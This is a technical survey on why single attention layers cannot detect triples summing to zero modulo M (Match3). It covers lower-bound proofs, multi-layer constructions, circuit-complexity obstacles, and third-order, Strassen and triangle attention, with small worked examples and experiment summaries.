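| 1, 1, 1, 8 | 0 | 1 |

Each column records Bob's set. His 16 possible sets produce all 16 patterns, so the columns shatter the four rows. In general, the split VC dimension of the first token's answer is at least (N − 1)/2.

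A small attention layer cannot produce that much variety. In each head, Bob's half of the list affects the first token's output only through his part of the denominator and the m entries of his part of the numerator. Across all H heads, that makes (m + 1)H real numbers, whatever the length of the list. The layer combines these with Alice's numbers using additions, divisions and the output feed-forward network. A single real number can store Bob's whole set in its digits, but a short calculation cannot read out every digit on demand. This follows from a 1995 theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum, which limits the VC dimension of any collection of functions with few parameters and few arithmetic steps, even when the parameters are arbitrary real numbers.

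At least one of the embedding dimension, the number of heads and the number of parameters in the output network must therefore grow as a power of N. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) cites a later version of the VC theorem, in which the limit is on the order of (steps × parameters)². If all three quantities are at most s, there are on the order of s² steps and s² parameters, so N can grow no faster than s⁸. Ignoring constant factors, a million tokens then require s to be at least about 6, while the bound with limited precision requires mpH to be at least about 230,000. The guarantee is thus far weaker with infinite precision, but it still rules out a layer of fixed size that works for all lengths.

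### What the method still assumes

The communication proof allows a feed-forward step of any complexity after the attention, but the VC proof requires a small one. Kozachinskiy explains that this restriction is unavoidable because, with exact arithmetic, one attention layer can pack the whole input into the digits of a number, and a large enough output network can then compute any function of the input.

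Some tasks are hard only because precision is limited. To check whether a string of bits is a palindrome, a head can compute a number proportional to

(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)/10 + (a₃ − b₃)/100 + …

where a₁, a₂, … are the bits from the front and b₁, b₂, … those from the back. The result is zero only for a palindrome, so a tiny output network can finish the job. The precision has to grow in proportion to the length of the string. With much less, the communication method shows that one small layer fails. The VC method finds no obstacle here, because each way of filling the back half fits exactly one front half. No column of the table has two 1s, so the columns cannot shatter even two rows, and the VC dimension is 1.

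The VC proof also requires the network to produce its answer at a token whose content is the same for every input, such as a blank token at the end. In the Match3 lists, the first token meets this requirement because it is always 1. Kozachinskiy uses the same setting for the problem of deciding whether any two integers in a list sum to zero. One small layer can solve Match2, where each token's output concerns only its own partner, but it cannot solve this problem even with infinite precision, because the output at one fixed token must account for all the pairs.

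Looking up a bit by its position illustrates the same point. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one layer can do this if the input ends with the position number and the network answers at that token. The query then contains the number, and a parabola-shaped score like the one in the Turing machine simulation selects the right bit. The impossibility result in *Strassen Attention* is consistent with this because it concerns an answer at an added blank token. The blank's query is the same for every input, so the layer reduces all the bits to a few averages before the position number can affect which bit it selects.

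In the 2026 paper on indexing, Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained networks on both versions of the task. When the position number came first and the network had to answer at a separate end token, one-layer softmax Transformers failed on 64 bits in every run, though two layers are enough in theory. When the number comes at the end, one layer is enough, and with polynomial positional encodings, nearly all the runs that could succeed in theory did. These experiments cover one task at short lengths, but their results fit the proofs closely.

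### Triples with a clue

Match3 is hard because the other two members of a triple can be anywhere in the input. Sanford and colleagues describe two variants in which the members' positions help the network find the triple.

In the first, the other two tokens must be neighbours: the answer for token i is 1 if xᵢ + xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁ = 0 (mod M) for some j. Two layers with one head each and m = 3 can compute this. The first layer uses positions to fetch each token's right-hand neighbour and adds the two numbers. The second runs the Match2 construction between the original integers and these sums. Take M = 10 and the list 3, 5, 2, 7:

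| Token | Sum with right-hand neighbour | Sum needed for a match | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 3 | 0 |

Token 3 matches through the adjacent tokens 5 and 2, and token 2 matches through the adjacent tokens 3 and 5. Token 5 belongs to the same triple, but 3 and 2 are not adjacent, so its output is 0 here, whereas it would be 1 in Match3. The restriction reduces the number of candidate pairs from about N²/2 to N − 1, few enough to assign each pair its own token.

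In the second variant, both other tokens must be within K positions of token i. One layer with one head can compute this, with m growing like K log N. The head copies the whole neighbourhood into one vector, and the feed-forward step searches it for triples. Each token writes its integer into one of 2K + 1 slots, given by the remainder when its position is divided by 2K + 1, so no two tokens in a neighbourhood use the same slot. For K = 1 and the list above, the tokens 3, 5 and 2 go into slots 1, 2 and 0. Averaging them gives the vector (2/3, 3/3, 5/3), and multiplying by 3 recovers the three integers. The feed-forward step then finds that 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.

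This requires a head that averages over exactly the right tokens. Sanford and colleagues prove that one head can average any q chosen positions out of N if m is at least of order q log N. The keys are random vectors of length m whose entries are equal in size but vary in sign. With m this large, for every set of q positions, some query gives those positions the same score and all others a clearly lower one. If the choice of positions is arbitrary, mp must be at least of order q, which they again prove with set disjointness.

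If the window is as wide as the whole list, one layer can solve Match3 without restrictions, with an embedding dimension of order N log N. The lower bound of N/log log N for a single layer is therefore within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

### Subject, verb and object

Language seems to be full of triples, since a model has to link a subject, a verb and an object to interpret a simple sentence. Sanford and colleagues expect Transformers to manage this because the three words usually stand close together, and because a model can first link two of them and then add the third. The two variants represent these clues. Sanford and colleagues also suggest that pair matching may be a basic operation in language, for instance to connect a pronoun to the noun it refers to, but that unrestricted triple matching is probably unnecessary.

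This is a conjecture. Neither variant models grammar, and the paper's experiments concern the averaging task, not text. In a sentence such as "The bridge that the engineers inspected last spring needs repairs", the verb comes seven words after its subject, so a narrow window would miss the link and the network would have to find it as a pair. Sanford and colleagues leave it to linguists and language researchers to look for practical tasks that require finding triples and that Transformers fail at.

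## How many layers triples require

The communication argument against Match3 applies only to a single layer. Alice and Bob both know the first token's query, so they can compute its output by exchanging few bits. In a second layer, every token's vector depends on what that token gathered in the first, and exchanging N such vectors would take more bits than sending the sets. Two layers can easily solve Match3 on the lists used in the proof.

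### Two layers for one token

Two layers can detect a match for the first token in the nine-token list from before, 1, 2, 1, 6, 1, 1, 11, 9, 1, with M = 16. The first token is always 1, so it has a match if two others sum to 15. The first layer checks whether each token has a partner that brings the sum to 15, using the Match2 construction with its target shifted by one. The tokens 6 and 9 sum to 15, so the feed-forward step sets a flag on both. In the second layer, the first token's attention gives flagged tokens a high score and averages the flags. The result is close to 1 if any token is flagged and 0 if none is.

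Both layers have one head and a small constant m. Sanford and colleagues describe the same solution for their own version of the lists and point out that two layers are more powerful than one.

The idea extends to arbitrary lists. An extra layer first copies one chosen token's integer to every position. The second layer can then flag each token that has a partner completing a triple with it and the chosen token, and the third can check for flags at the chosen token's position. Three small layers are therefore enough to find the answer for any single token. Match3 is harder because it requires answers for all N tokens at once, and handling them one after another would take 3N layers.

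### Trying every pair

Sanford and colleagues' construction for the full task checks pairs of positions instead. It uses a single head and works whenever m times the depth is at least a constant times N². Each layer has its own batch of pairs. The head copies the integers at those positions into every token's vector, each in its own slot, and the feed-forward step checks whether any pair in the batch completes a triple with the token's own integer. If so, it sets an answer bit, which later layers do not change.

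For the list 3, 7, 4, 8 with M = 10, the layer with the pair 4, 8 sets the bit of token 8, because 4 + 8 + 8 = 20. The layer that pairs 3 with itself sets the bit of token 4.

A list of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 pairs, counting each token paired with itself. With m = 128, a layer can check 63 pairs, so the network needs 7,945 layers. With m = 4, a layer can check only one pair, so the network needs 500,500 layers, whereas processing one token at a time takes 3,000 layers.

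These figures apply to particular constructions. No theorem shows that the depth has to grow with N, let alone linearly. The proved bound shows only that one small layer is not enough.

### The conjecture of 2023

Sanford and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that extra layers do not help much. They expect that, for every modulus M above N, any Transformer that computes Match3 must have size mpHD at least some fixed power of N.

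The supporting argument uses lists with M = N⁴. Half of the lists are random, and because the modulus M is so large, each contains a triple with probability at most 1/N. Each of the other lists has one triple planted at random positions. Any part of such a list that lacks one of the triple's three members looks completely random, so the network must combine information from all three to detect the triple.

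The next assumption is that after D layers a token can have information from at most K = mpHD of the inputs. Once a token has information from two members of the triple, one more attention step can find the third. The chance that a given token has information from two of them is about 3(K/N)², so the chance that any of the N tokens does is at most about 3K²/N. For a million tokens and K = 100, that is 3%. The network is likely to succeed only when K gets close to √N, which is 1,000 here.

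The unproved step is the limit of K inputs, which the paper supports only with an informal argument. A vector with few bits can contain only a little information about the list, but that information can depend on every token. For example, the sum of all N integers modulo M is a single number, and changing any one integer changes it. The argument also assumes that the inputs a token draws on are independent of where the triple is, although attention selects tokens by their content.

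### Layers as rounds of parallel computation

An algorithm that mixes information from all the tokens could therefore get below the supposed limit. The theory of parallel algorithms is a good place to look for one, and *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) connects that theory to Transformers.

The analysis uses a model called Massively Parallel Computation, in which many machines divide an input that is too large for any one of them. In each round, a machine can compute anything from the contents of its own memory and then exchange messages with the others, but it can't send or receive more than its memory holds. A Transformer similarly alternates between feed-forward steps, which act as local computation, and attention, which delivers messages.

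They prove that if an algorithm takes R rounds and its machines can each store about N^δ numbers, a Transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate it. The Transformer needs an embedding dimension of order N^(4δ) log N and on the order of log log N heads. Delivering the messages is the hard part, because a head returns only an average of the messages sent to a token. The construction therefore writes several copies of each message into a long, mostly empty vector, so that the recipient can recover the messages from their average.

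The theorem is uninformative for machines with memory of N^(1/4) or more, because the factor of 4 in the exponent then allows vectors of length at least N, which could hold the entire input. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states a sharper version. The number of layers is still proportional to R, but the width (m times the number of heads) only has to exceed the memory by a factor of N to an arbitrarily small power. Conversely, an algorithm can simulate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L, but it may need N² machines.

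### A modulus about as large as the list

No analysis of Match3 along these lines seems to have been published, so the next two constructions are arguments that combine known results, not cited theorems. The first is for moduli proportional to N, such as M = 2N − 2, the modulus for which *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* proves its one-layer bound.

When M is this small, it is possible to count how many pairs give each remainder. The list 3, 7, 4, 8 with M = 10 has 16 ordered pairs, counting each token paired with itself:

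| Pair sum mod 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A token x belongs to a triple exactly when the count for −x is not zero. Token 3 needs a pair that sums to 7, and there are two. No pair sums to 3, so token 7 is not in a triple. Tokens 4 and 8 need pairs that sum to 6 and 2, and both exist, so the answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, as before.

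Counting the pairs one by one takes N² steps, but the fast Fourier transform can count them in about M log M steps. The method starts with a row of zeros and ones that marks which remainders occur in the list, transforms the row, squares every entry and transforms the result back. The transform has about log₂ M stages, each of which combines every entry with one other entry at a position fixed in advance.

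A Transformer can carry this out as follows:

1. In one layer, the tokens divide the possible remainders among themselves and check which of them occur in the list. This is a search for equal integers, so the Match2 construction works with a change of sign.
2. Each stage of the transform takes one layer. A token fetches the entries it needs by position, and the feed-forward step combines them. After the last stage, it also squares them.
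3. The reverse transform takes the same number of layers.
4. In a last layer, each token looks up the count for −x.

For 1,000 tokens and M = 1,998, the row needs at least 2M − 1 = 3,995 entries so that different sums do not share an entry. The next power of two is 4,096 = 2¹², so the network has 1 + 12 + 12 + 1 = 26 layers. Each token stores at most five entries, so a few heads are enough. To avoid rounding errors, the network can calculate with remainders modulo a suitable prime, such as 12,289, instead of the usual sines and cosines. For a million tokens and M = 2N − 2, the same method takes 46 layers.

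The depth and the precision both grow with log N while m and H stay fixed, so the size grows like (log N)², more slowly than any power of N. The depth can also stay constant, because machines with memory N^δ can perform many stages at once and finish in a number of rounds that depends only on δ. The simulation theorem then gives a fixed number of layers, with m below any chosen power of N.

The conjecture is false as stated because it covers every modulus above N. The argument for it fails in this case at the step identified above, because an entry of the transform depends on all the tokens.

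### Larger moduli

The transform needs about M/N entries per token, so it is useless for M = N⁴. Replacing the integers by their remainders modulo a smaller number doesn't help either. With 1,000 tokens and about 2,000 remainders, each remainder would again have about 250 pairs, nearly all false matches. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) say such collisions are why this shrinking alone does not give fast algorithms for the related problem 3SUM.

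A second construction works for every modulus M. It sorts the integers, removes repeats and cuts the sorted list into √N blocks of √N integers each. Every matching triple sums to 0, M or 2M, and its members come from some combination of three blocks. Few combinations can produce one of these sums, because replacing all three blocks with the next ones in the list gives only larger sums. In a series of such replacements, at most one combination can produce a given target sum. There are at most 3N of these series and three targets, so at most 9N combinations can contain a matching triple. For a million tokens, that is nine million out of a billion combinations.

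Each of N machines can then check nine combinations with memory for on the order of √N integers. Sorting, distributing the blocks and collecting the results take a constant number of rounds. By Liu and colleagues' simulation, a constant number of layers with a width only slightly above √N is therefore enough for Match3 with any modulus. This is almost exactly the threshold in the 2023 argument. Whether a much smaller network is enough for large moduli remains open.

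Progress on 3SUM does not settle how many layers a Transformer needs to detect triples. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that sum to zero, and for decades theorists assumed that no algorithm could solve it in much less than n² time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes this assumption with an algorithm that runs in n^1.9992 time, which the AI model Claude discovered. But an attention layer already compares all N² pairs of tokens, so the old assumption did not rule out a small Transformer for Match3, and the new algorithm does not provide one.

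Additional tokens would also make the task easy. With about N²/2 blank tokens after the input, each pair could have its own token to store its sum, and the Match2 construction could compare these sums with the original integers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) tested something similar. A four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters learned a version of 3SUM when meaningless filler tokens followed the input, but failed without them. In one experiment, the inputs had 14 items and 184 filler tokens, close to the 182 ordered pairs of different items. With all but the last attention layer frozen, accuracy rose with the number of filler tokens available. At 14 items, though, a network of this width could collect the whole input in one vector, so without filler, training failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

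### Why a proof would be news about circuits

The results on circuits do not settle the conjecture. Match3 is in TC0, because a circuit with about N³ gates can check every triple at once, so the TC0 bound on Transformers does not rule out their computing it. A proof that several small layers are not enough would have to distinguish between problems inside TC0, and complexity theory has few tools for doing that.

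In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) make the obstacle precise for encoders. They show that an encoder with 6L layers and mpH of order (s/n)² can simulate any symmetric circuit of depth L with s wires on n inputs. In a symmetric circuit, each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1, as with majority and parity gates.

In the simulation, heads fetch a gate's input bits by position. If a gate has more inputs than one token has heads, several tokens each count a share of the inputs, and another head averages their counts. The remaining layers use the total to look up the gate's output.

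If someone proved that encoders with 18 layers need mpH of at least n^0.1 for Match3, it would follow that symmetric circuits of depth three need on the order of n^1.05 wires for the same task. For a million inputs, that is about two million wires instead of one million. For problems like this one, nobody can prove even that such circuits need more than proportionally many wires in n. The standard technique fixes most of the inputs at random until the circuit becomes simple, but it fails here because a parity gate remains a parity gate when some of its inputs are fixed. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described lower bounds for encoders as a potential breakthrough in circuit complexity.

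The simulation lets the weights differ from one position to the next. If all positions had to share them, a small network could store only a few bits of information about its task, and a lower bound would follow from that alone. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of bound uninteresting because it is not specific to Transformers. The conjecture avoids such a bound by allowing the feed-forward steps to be any function of a token and its position.

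*Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) proves a bound for several layers without any unproved assumption, but its method does not apply to Match3. The bound says that to find two vertices of a directed graph that point at each other, the product of m, p, H and the depth must be at least of order n. The method relies on each token starting with far more information than a small vector can hold, since the n tokens describe n² possible edges. A token in Match3 is a single integer of about log N bits.

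### Composing functions in a decoder

For decoders, there is a proof for several layers, but it concerns a different task, the composition of functions. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) introduced this task in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, with questions such as when someone's father was born. Answering requires finding the father in one list and then his birthday in another. They proved that one small attention layer cannot do this for long lists. They call this an inherent weakness of the architecture and connect it to hallucinations. With two layers, however, the last token can fetch the father in the first layer and the birthday in the second.

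Chen and colleagues generalise the task to L steps. The input contains L tables, a starting value i₀ and a query with numbers w₁, w₂ and so on. The first table turns i₀ into i₁. The second gives i₂ for each combination of w₁ and i₁. The third uses w₂ and i₂, and so on up to i_L. The input lists the tables in reverse order and ends with the query.

A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve this at small size. Its last token fetches i₀ in the first layer, i₁ in the second and so on. With one layer fewer, it needs a far greater width. Chen and colleagues prove that L layers fail whenever

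mpH ≤ n^(1/16^L)

where n is the length of the input and L grows no faster than roughly log log n. A single missing layer thus raises the required width from a power of log n to a power of n.

The power is tiny, however:

| Layers and steps L | Proved to fail if mpH is at most | For a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/16) | 2.4 |
| 2 | n^(1/256) | 1.06 |
| 3 | n^(1/4096) | 1.003 |

Any real network exceeds these values. The one-layer bound would reach 1,000 only with an input of 10⁴⁸ tokens, and the two-layer bound only with 10⁷⁶⁸. The theorem proves that there is a tradeoff between depth and width, but it does not show that the tradeoff matters at any practical input length.

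The proof gives each table, the starting value and the query to separate players, and treats each layer as a round of messages. Because of the mask, players can retain information only from earlier parts of the input. A player with an early table can answer a later player's request but must then forget it. Each message can contain only about 2mpH bits per token of the recipient's input, and the tables are chosen so that each is far longer than all those after it. The later players can therefore learn only a small part of the early tables.

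Chen and colleagues show by induction that after every round, a large set of possible early tables still leads to the same messages. After L rounds, two versions of the final table are still possible, and they differ in an entry the answer may depend on. The player with the query has received the same messages for both, so the network gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one.

The numbers in the query are essential because without them the network could do several steps at once. An entry in the first table could look up its continuation in the second while the last token was still fetching i₀. With the numbers, the continuation depends on w₁, which the mask hides from the tables. An encoder has no mask, so it can send the query to every token in its first layer and then combine steps in parallel. It needs at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers, or 9 for 16 steps, compared with 17 for the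 decoder construction.

A chain of thought also removes the difficulty, since a one-layer decoder can output one intermediate value at a time. Unlike earlier proofs that a chain of thought adds power, this one does not rely on unproved assumptions about complexity classes.

Later work has reused the method. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies decoders that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation and compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary. A decoder with L − 1 layers of ordinary attention still fails at the L-step task even when 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention follow each one. For L = 2, that is one ordinary layer followed by 4,096 linear ones. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same communication model to bound the width of constant-depth decoders on a repeated-lookup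 task.

None of these theorems covers Match3. They depend on the order of the input's parts, but a triple can be anywhere in the list.

### Following a chain of k lookups

A decoder can combine steps in parallel if the lookups do not depend on anything later in the input. The 2024 paper by Sanford and colleagues shows this with a task called k-hop. From the current token, go back to its most recent earlier occurrence and move to the token that followed it. That is one hop, and the task is to make k of them. Take the sequence

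d e c d b c a b a

and start at the last a. The previous a is at position 7, and b follows it at position 8. The b before that is at position 5, followed by c at position 6. Two more hops lead to d at position 4 and e at position 2, so the answer for k = 4 is e.

Making one hop per layer would take at least k layers, but doubling is much faster. In the first layer, every token copies its predecessor, and in the second it finds the destination of its own first hop. From then on, each layer doubles the distance, because a token can fetch the destination already stored at its own destination:

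| Token | After layer 2 (1 hop) | After layer 3 (2 hops) | After layer 4 (4 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a at position 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| b at position 8 | 6 | 4 | none |
| c at position 6 | 4 | 2 | none |
| d at position 4 | 2 | none | none |

For k hops, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding down, so a thousand hops take 11 layers. In experiments, trained Transformers followed the same threshold, and their attention patterns resembled the construction.

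The matching lower bound, that small Transformers need depth on the order of log k, is conditional. It follows from the simulation of layers by parallel rounds and the conjecture that machines with limited memory need on the order of log N rounds to tell one cycle of N points from two cycles of N/2 points. The two graphs look the same locally. Most experts on parallel algorithms believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

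## Attention that compares three tokens at once

Extra layers let a network assemble a triple from pairs. The alternative is to change the attention step so that each score depends on three tokens. Sanford and colleagues define such a step, called third-order attention, in the paper that proves the one-layer limit for Match3.

### Scoring pairs of keys

In third-order attention every token has one query q, two keys a and b, and two values v and w. Token i's query gets a score against every ordered pair of tokens j and k. The score multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the m products:

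s(i, j, k) = Σ_c q_i[c] · a_j[c] · b_k[c]

Softmax turns token i's N² scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the entry-by-entry products of v_j and w_k. In matrix form the step is

softmax(XQ((XK¹) ⋆ (XK²))ᵀ)((XV¹) ⋆ (XV²))

where ⋆ multiplies every row of one matrix with every row of the other, entry by entry, and so produces N² rows.

Match3 then needs only a longer version of the Match2 construction. Each integer x again becomes the angle θ = 2πx/M, and the cosine of three added angles is a sum of four products:

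cos(θᵢ + θⱼ + θₖ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ cos θₖ − cos θᵢ sin θⱼ sin θₖ − sin θᵢ cos θⱼ sin θₖ − sin θᵢ sin θⱼ cos θₖ

Every product has exactly one factor from each token, so four vector entries are enough to compute the cosine. A fifth is for the blank token, which gives m = 5:

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of i, divided by c | cos θᵢ | −cos θᵢ | sin θᵢ | sin θᵢ | 1 |
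| First key of j | cos θⱼ | sin θⱼ | −cos θⱼ | sin θⱼ | 0 |
| Second key of k | cos θₖ | sin θₖ | sin θₖ | −cos θₖ | 0 |
| Both keys of the blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The blank paired with itself scores c, the same as a perfect match. For the list 3, 7, 4, 8 with M = 10 and c = 30, the outputs are 0.668, 0.010, 0.668 and 0.668, and the correct answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1. Token 3 has two matching pairs, (3, 4) and (4, 3), which share the weight with the blank pair, so its output is close to 2/3.

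The communication argument fails here because the softmax sum now includes pairs with one token in Alice's half and the other in Bob's. Neither can compute those terms alone, so the sum no longer splits into two short messages.

Comparing three tokens at once requires N³ scores per head instead of N², which for 1,000 tokens means a billion instead of a million. Sanford and colleagues present the mechanism as a theoretical construct, but they point out that it could take less computation than an ordinary Transformer on a task where the ordinary one needs m, H and depth so large that they outweigh the extra factor of N.

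### Strassen attention

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* proposes a cheaper score that still depends on three tokens. Each token has three vectors f, g and h, and the score adds up three ordinary dot products:

s(i, j, k) = fᵢ·gⱼ + gⱼ·hₖ + hₖ·fᵢ

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the unnormalised weight of a triple is XᵢⱼYⱼₖZₖᵢ, where X, Y and Z are N × N matrices of exponentials for pairs. Summing these weights over all j and k gives the i-th diagonal entry of XYZ. The layer therefore computes XY with one matrix multiplication, then finds the diagonal of (XY)Z in about N² more steps. The numerator of the average works the same way, with one matrix multiplication for each entry of the value vectors.

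Multiplying two N × N matrices by the school method takes N³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about N^2.81, and the best known exponent is now about 2.372. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-attention*, note that the methods with the lowest exponents are highly theoretical and that practical software uses methods with an exponent of 2.81 or 3. The layer's more tangible benefits are that it stores N² numbers instead of N³ and that it uses matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very well.

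Dot products of pairs can detect a triple by using a square. The expression −(a + b + c)² reaches its maximum of zero exactly when a + b + c = 0, and expanding it gives only squares of single numbers and products of two. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use one head for sums of M and another for sums of 2M, the only possible multiples of M once the inputs exclude zero, with an embedding dimension of 8. A tiny bonus that differs for every pair breaks ties, so each head returns the two integers that bring the sum closest to its target, and the feed-forward step checks whether the sum is right. In the list above, the second head returns 4 and 8 for token 8, which gives a sum of 20. For token 7, the closest sums are 13 for the first head and 19 or 21 for the second, so no triple containing it matches.

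One layer of constant size also solves three tasks that are beyond a small layer of ordinary attention:

- function composition, such as finding someone's father and then his birthday;
- composition of relations, such as finding all pairs of researchers who have a co-author in common;
- a "quotient" version, which asks whether two researchers have different co-authors at the same university.

The quotient version also separates Strassen attention from triangular attention, an older mechanism in which each token stands for a pair and the token for (i, j) combines the tokens for (i, k) and (k, j). Triangular attention suits common co-authors, where the same person k links both sides. In the quotient version, two different people form the link, and the paper proves that a small layer cannot solve this version even with a mix of ordinary and triangular heads.

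### Training on small tasks

Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained one-layer networks on all four tasks, with 50,000 examples per task and eight runs per network. For Match3 the lists had 30 to 35 integers with M = 37, and the networks had two heads and an embedding dimension of 128. Only Strassen and third-order attention reached high accuracy on every task. Strassen attention did slightly better than third-order attention on Match3 and function composition, trained faster, and was more stable on two of the tasks. In a separate test on one graphics card, third-order attention ran into hardware limits beyond about 1,600 tokens with vectors as short as 64 or 128. Strassen attention reached those limits at the same length with vectors of 512 or more, while ordinary attention ran with 16,384 tokens and vectors of 2,048.

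Two features of the Match3 experiment weaken it as a test of the theory. An ordinary head with 128 dimensions can copy all 35 integers into every token, so the one-layer bound doesn't explain why ordinary attention did worse. The cause must be training, or a feed-forward network too small to search the copied list. The dataset also contains at most 5,000 independently generated lists, and the rest are reorderings of them. The data was split randomly into training and validation sets, so most validation lists probably have a reordered copy in the training set. All the networks had the same copies to learn from, so their ranking is still informative, but their accuracies are weak evidence of how they would perform on unseen lists.

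In *Beyond Pairwise Attention*, Amiraslani and Gao (2026) compare changing the attention mechanism with adding layers. Their mechanism, HOMA, runs ordinary and third-order attention side by side and merges the outputs with a small neural network. On one task, computing the parity of five bits at fixed positions near each token, HOMA succeeded with one layer, while ordinary attention failed within the training budget at 1, 6 and 12 layers.

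The networks in this test, however, had no feed-forward steps. With one, an ordinary head could average the five bits and the feed-forward step could look up the parity from that average. HOMA's merging network gave it a nonlinear step that the other networks lacked. When Amiraslani and Gao replaced the merging network with a plain sum, one layer reached 95% at an embedding size of 64, about the same as third-order attention alone (94%). Third-order attention does seem to help here, but the experiment doesn't show that twelve complete Transformer layers would fail.

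### Triangles in protein models

Protein structure prediction is the field where operations on triples are already routine. AlphaFold and its successors store a vector zᵢⱼ for every pair of residues, the building blocks of a protein, because distances within any three residues have to be consistent with each other. One of their operations, triangle multiplication, updates a pair through every possible third residue:

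new zᵢⱼ = Σₖ (A zᵢₖ) ⊙ (B zⱼₖ)

where A and B are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This takes on the order of N³ steps, but as in Strassen attention they are matrix multiplications.

Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations*, tested triangle multiplication on a version of Match3 where the network outputs one answer per list, indicating whether any three different elements sum to zero. They used lists of N = 16 integers with M = 64, a hidden dimension of 8 and networks of 900 to 1,100 parameters. With very little training data, every network did poorly. As data and depth increased, ordinary attention consistently did worse than both third-order attention and triangle multiplication. In shallow networks, triangle multiplication also did better than third-order attention. Both methods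 take N³ steps, so the advantage plausibly comes from storing a vector for every pair.

The task may have a shortcut, though. A list of 16 integers has 560 triples, so a random list contains about nine matches on average, and lists without any are rare. A list of only odd numbers, for example, has no matches, because three odd numbers never sum to a multiple of 64. In a balanced dataset, a network might therefore do better than chance by counting even numbers.

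The results on real proteins are more convincing. After full training, the model built on triangle multiplication scored 0.78 on a measure of local accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.70 for a Transformer without pair updates. Training took 269 GPU-days for the first model and 232 for the second. The comparison can't separate the effect of the triangles from that of the pair vectors, but together they clearly beat ordinary attention over single residues.

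### A test in large language models

Third-order attention was earlier called 2-simplicial attention, named after the triangle, or 2-simplex, that three tokens form. Clift, Doryn, Murfet and Wallbridge proposed it in 2019, and Roy, Chou and colleagues tried it in sizeable language models in *Fast and Simplex* (2025).

"Fast and Simplex: 2-Simplicial Attention in Triton" avoids the cubic growth in computation with a sliding window. Each query attends to pairs formed from 512 first keys and 32 second keys, which makes 16,384 pairs however long the text is. By the paper's count, this takes as much computation as ordinary attention over about 48,000 tokens, so the windowed layer needs more computation than ordinary attention on shorter texts. Every fourth layer uses the new attention.

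The models activate 1 to 3.5 billion of their 57 to 176 billion parameters per token. The table gives the change in loss relative to an ordinary Transformer trained on the same number of tokens, so negative numbers are improvements. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, MMLU and MMLU-pro contain exam questions, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

| Active parameters | GSM8k | MMLU | MMLU-pro | MBPP |
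|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.79% | +0.19% | −0.01% | +0.88% |
| 2 billion | −1.51% | −1.19% | −0.71% | −1.00% |
| 3.5 billion | −2.27% | −1.06% | −2.15% | −0.45% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the new attention improves the scaling exponent, the rate at which loss falls as models grow, by 7% to 20% depending on the benchmark. That would be significant, since most architecture changes leave the exponent alone. But each exponent comes from a line through three points, and on MMLU and MBPP the advantage was smaller at 3.5 billion parameters than at 2 billion. The improvement over ordinary attention at the two larger sizes is better supported than the claim about scaling. Roy and colleagues also describe their code as far from ready for production.

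These gains have little to do with Match3 on long lists, because a windowed layer misses any triple that doesn't fit in the window. The paper also misstates a theorem by Sanford and colleagues, which covers a single layer of ordinary attention. It cites them for a proof that ordinary attention needs exponentially many layers for Match3, but no such proof exists.

Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, remove the window. They approximate the exponential of a score by a dot product of 128 random features, so a running total can summarise all the first keys and the layer loops only over the second keys. Computation then grows with N² instead of N³. They replaced the six ordinary attention layers in a 24-layer model that mixes linear and ordinary attention. After 15 billion training tokens, validation loss was 2.32, compared with 2.35 for the original model, and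 perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 38 instead of 40.

This result comes from one run at one model size. The new layer uses about 33,000 operations for each pair of tokens in each head, compared with about 500 for an ordinary head with m = 128, so the comparison matched training data but not computation.

### How cheap can the score be?

Chakrabarti and colleagues treat all these scores as cases of one scheme, in which a polynomial specifies which tokens the score compares. They report that, under standard assumptions, the best possible running time for exact computation is N³ for third-order attention and N^ω for Strassen attention, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. These assumptions are conjectures of the same general kind as the one about 3SUM that was disproved in 2026.

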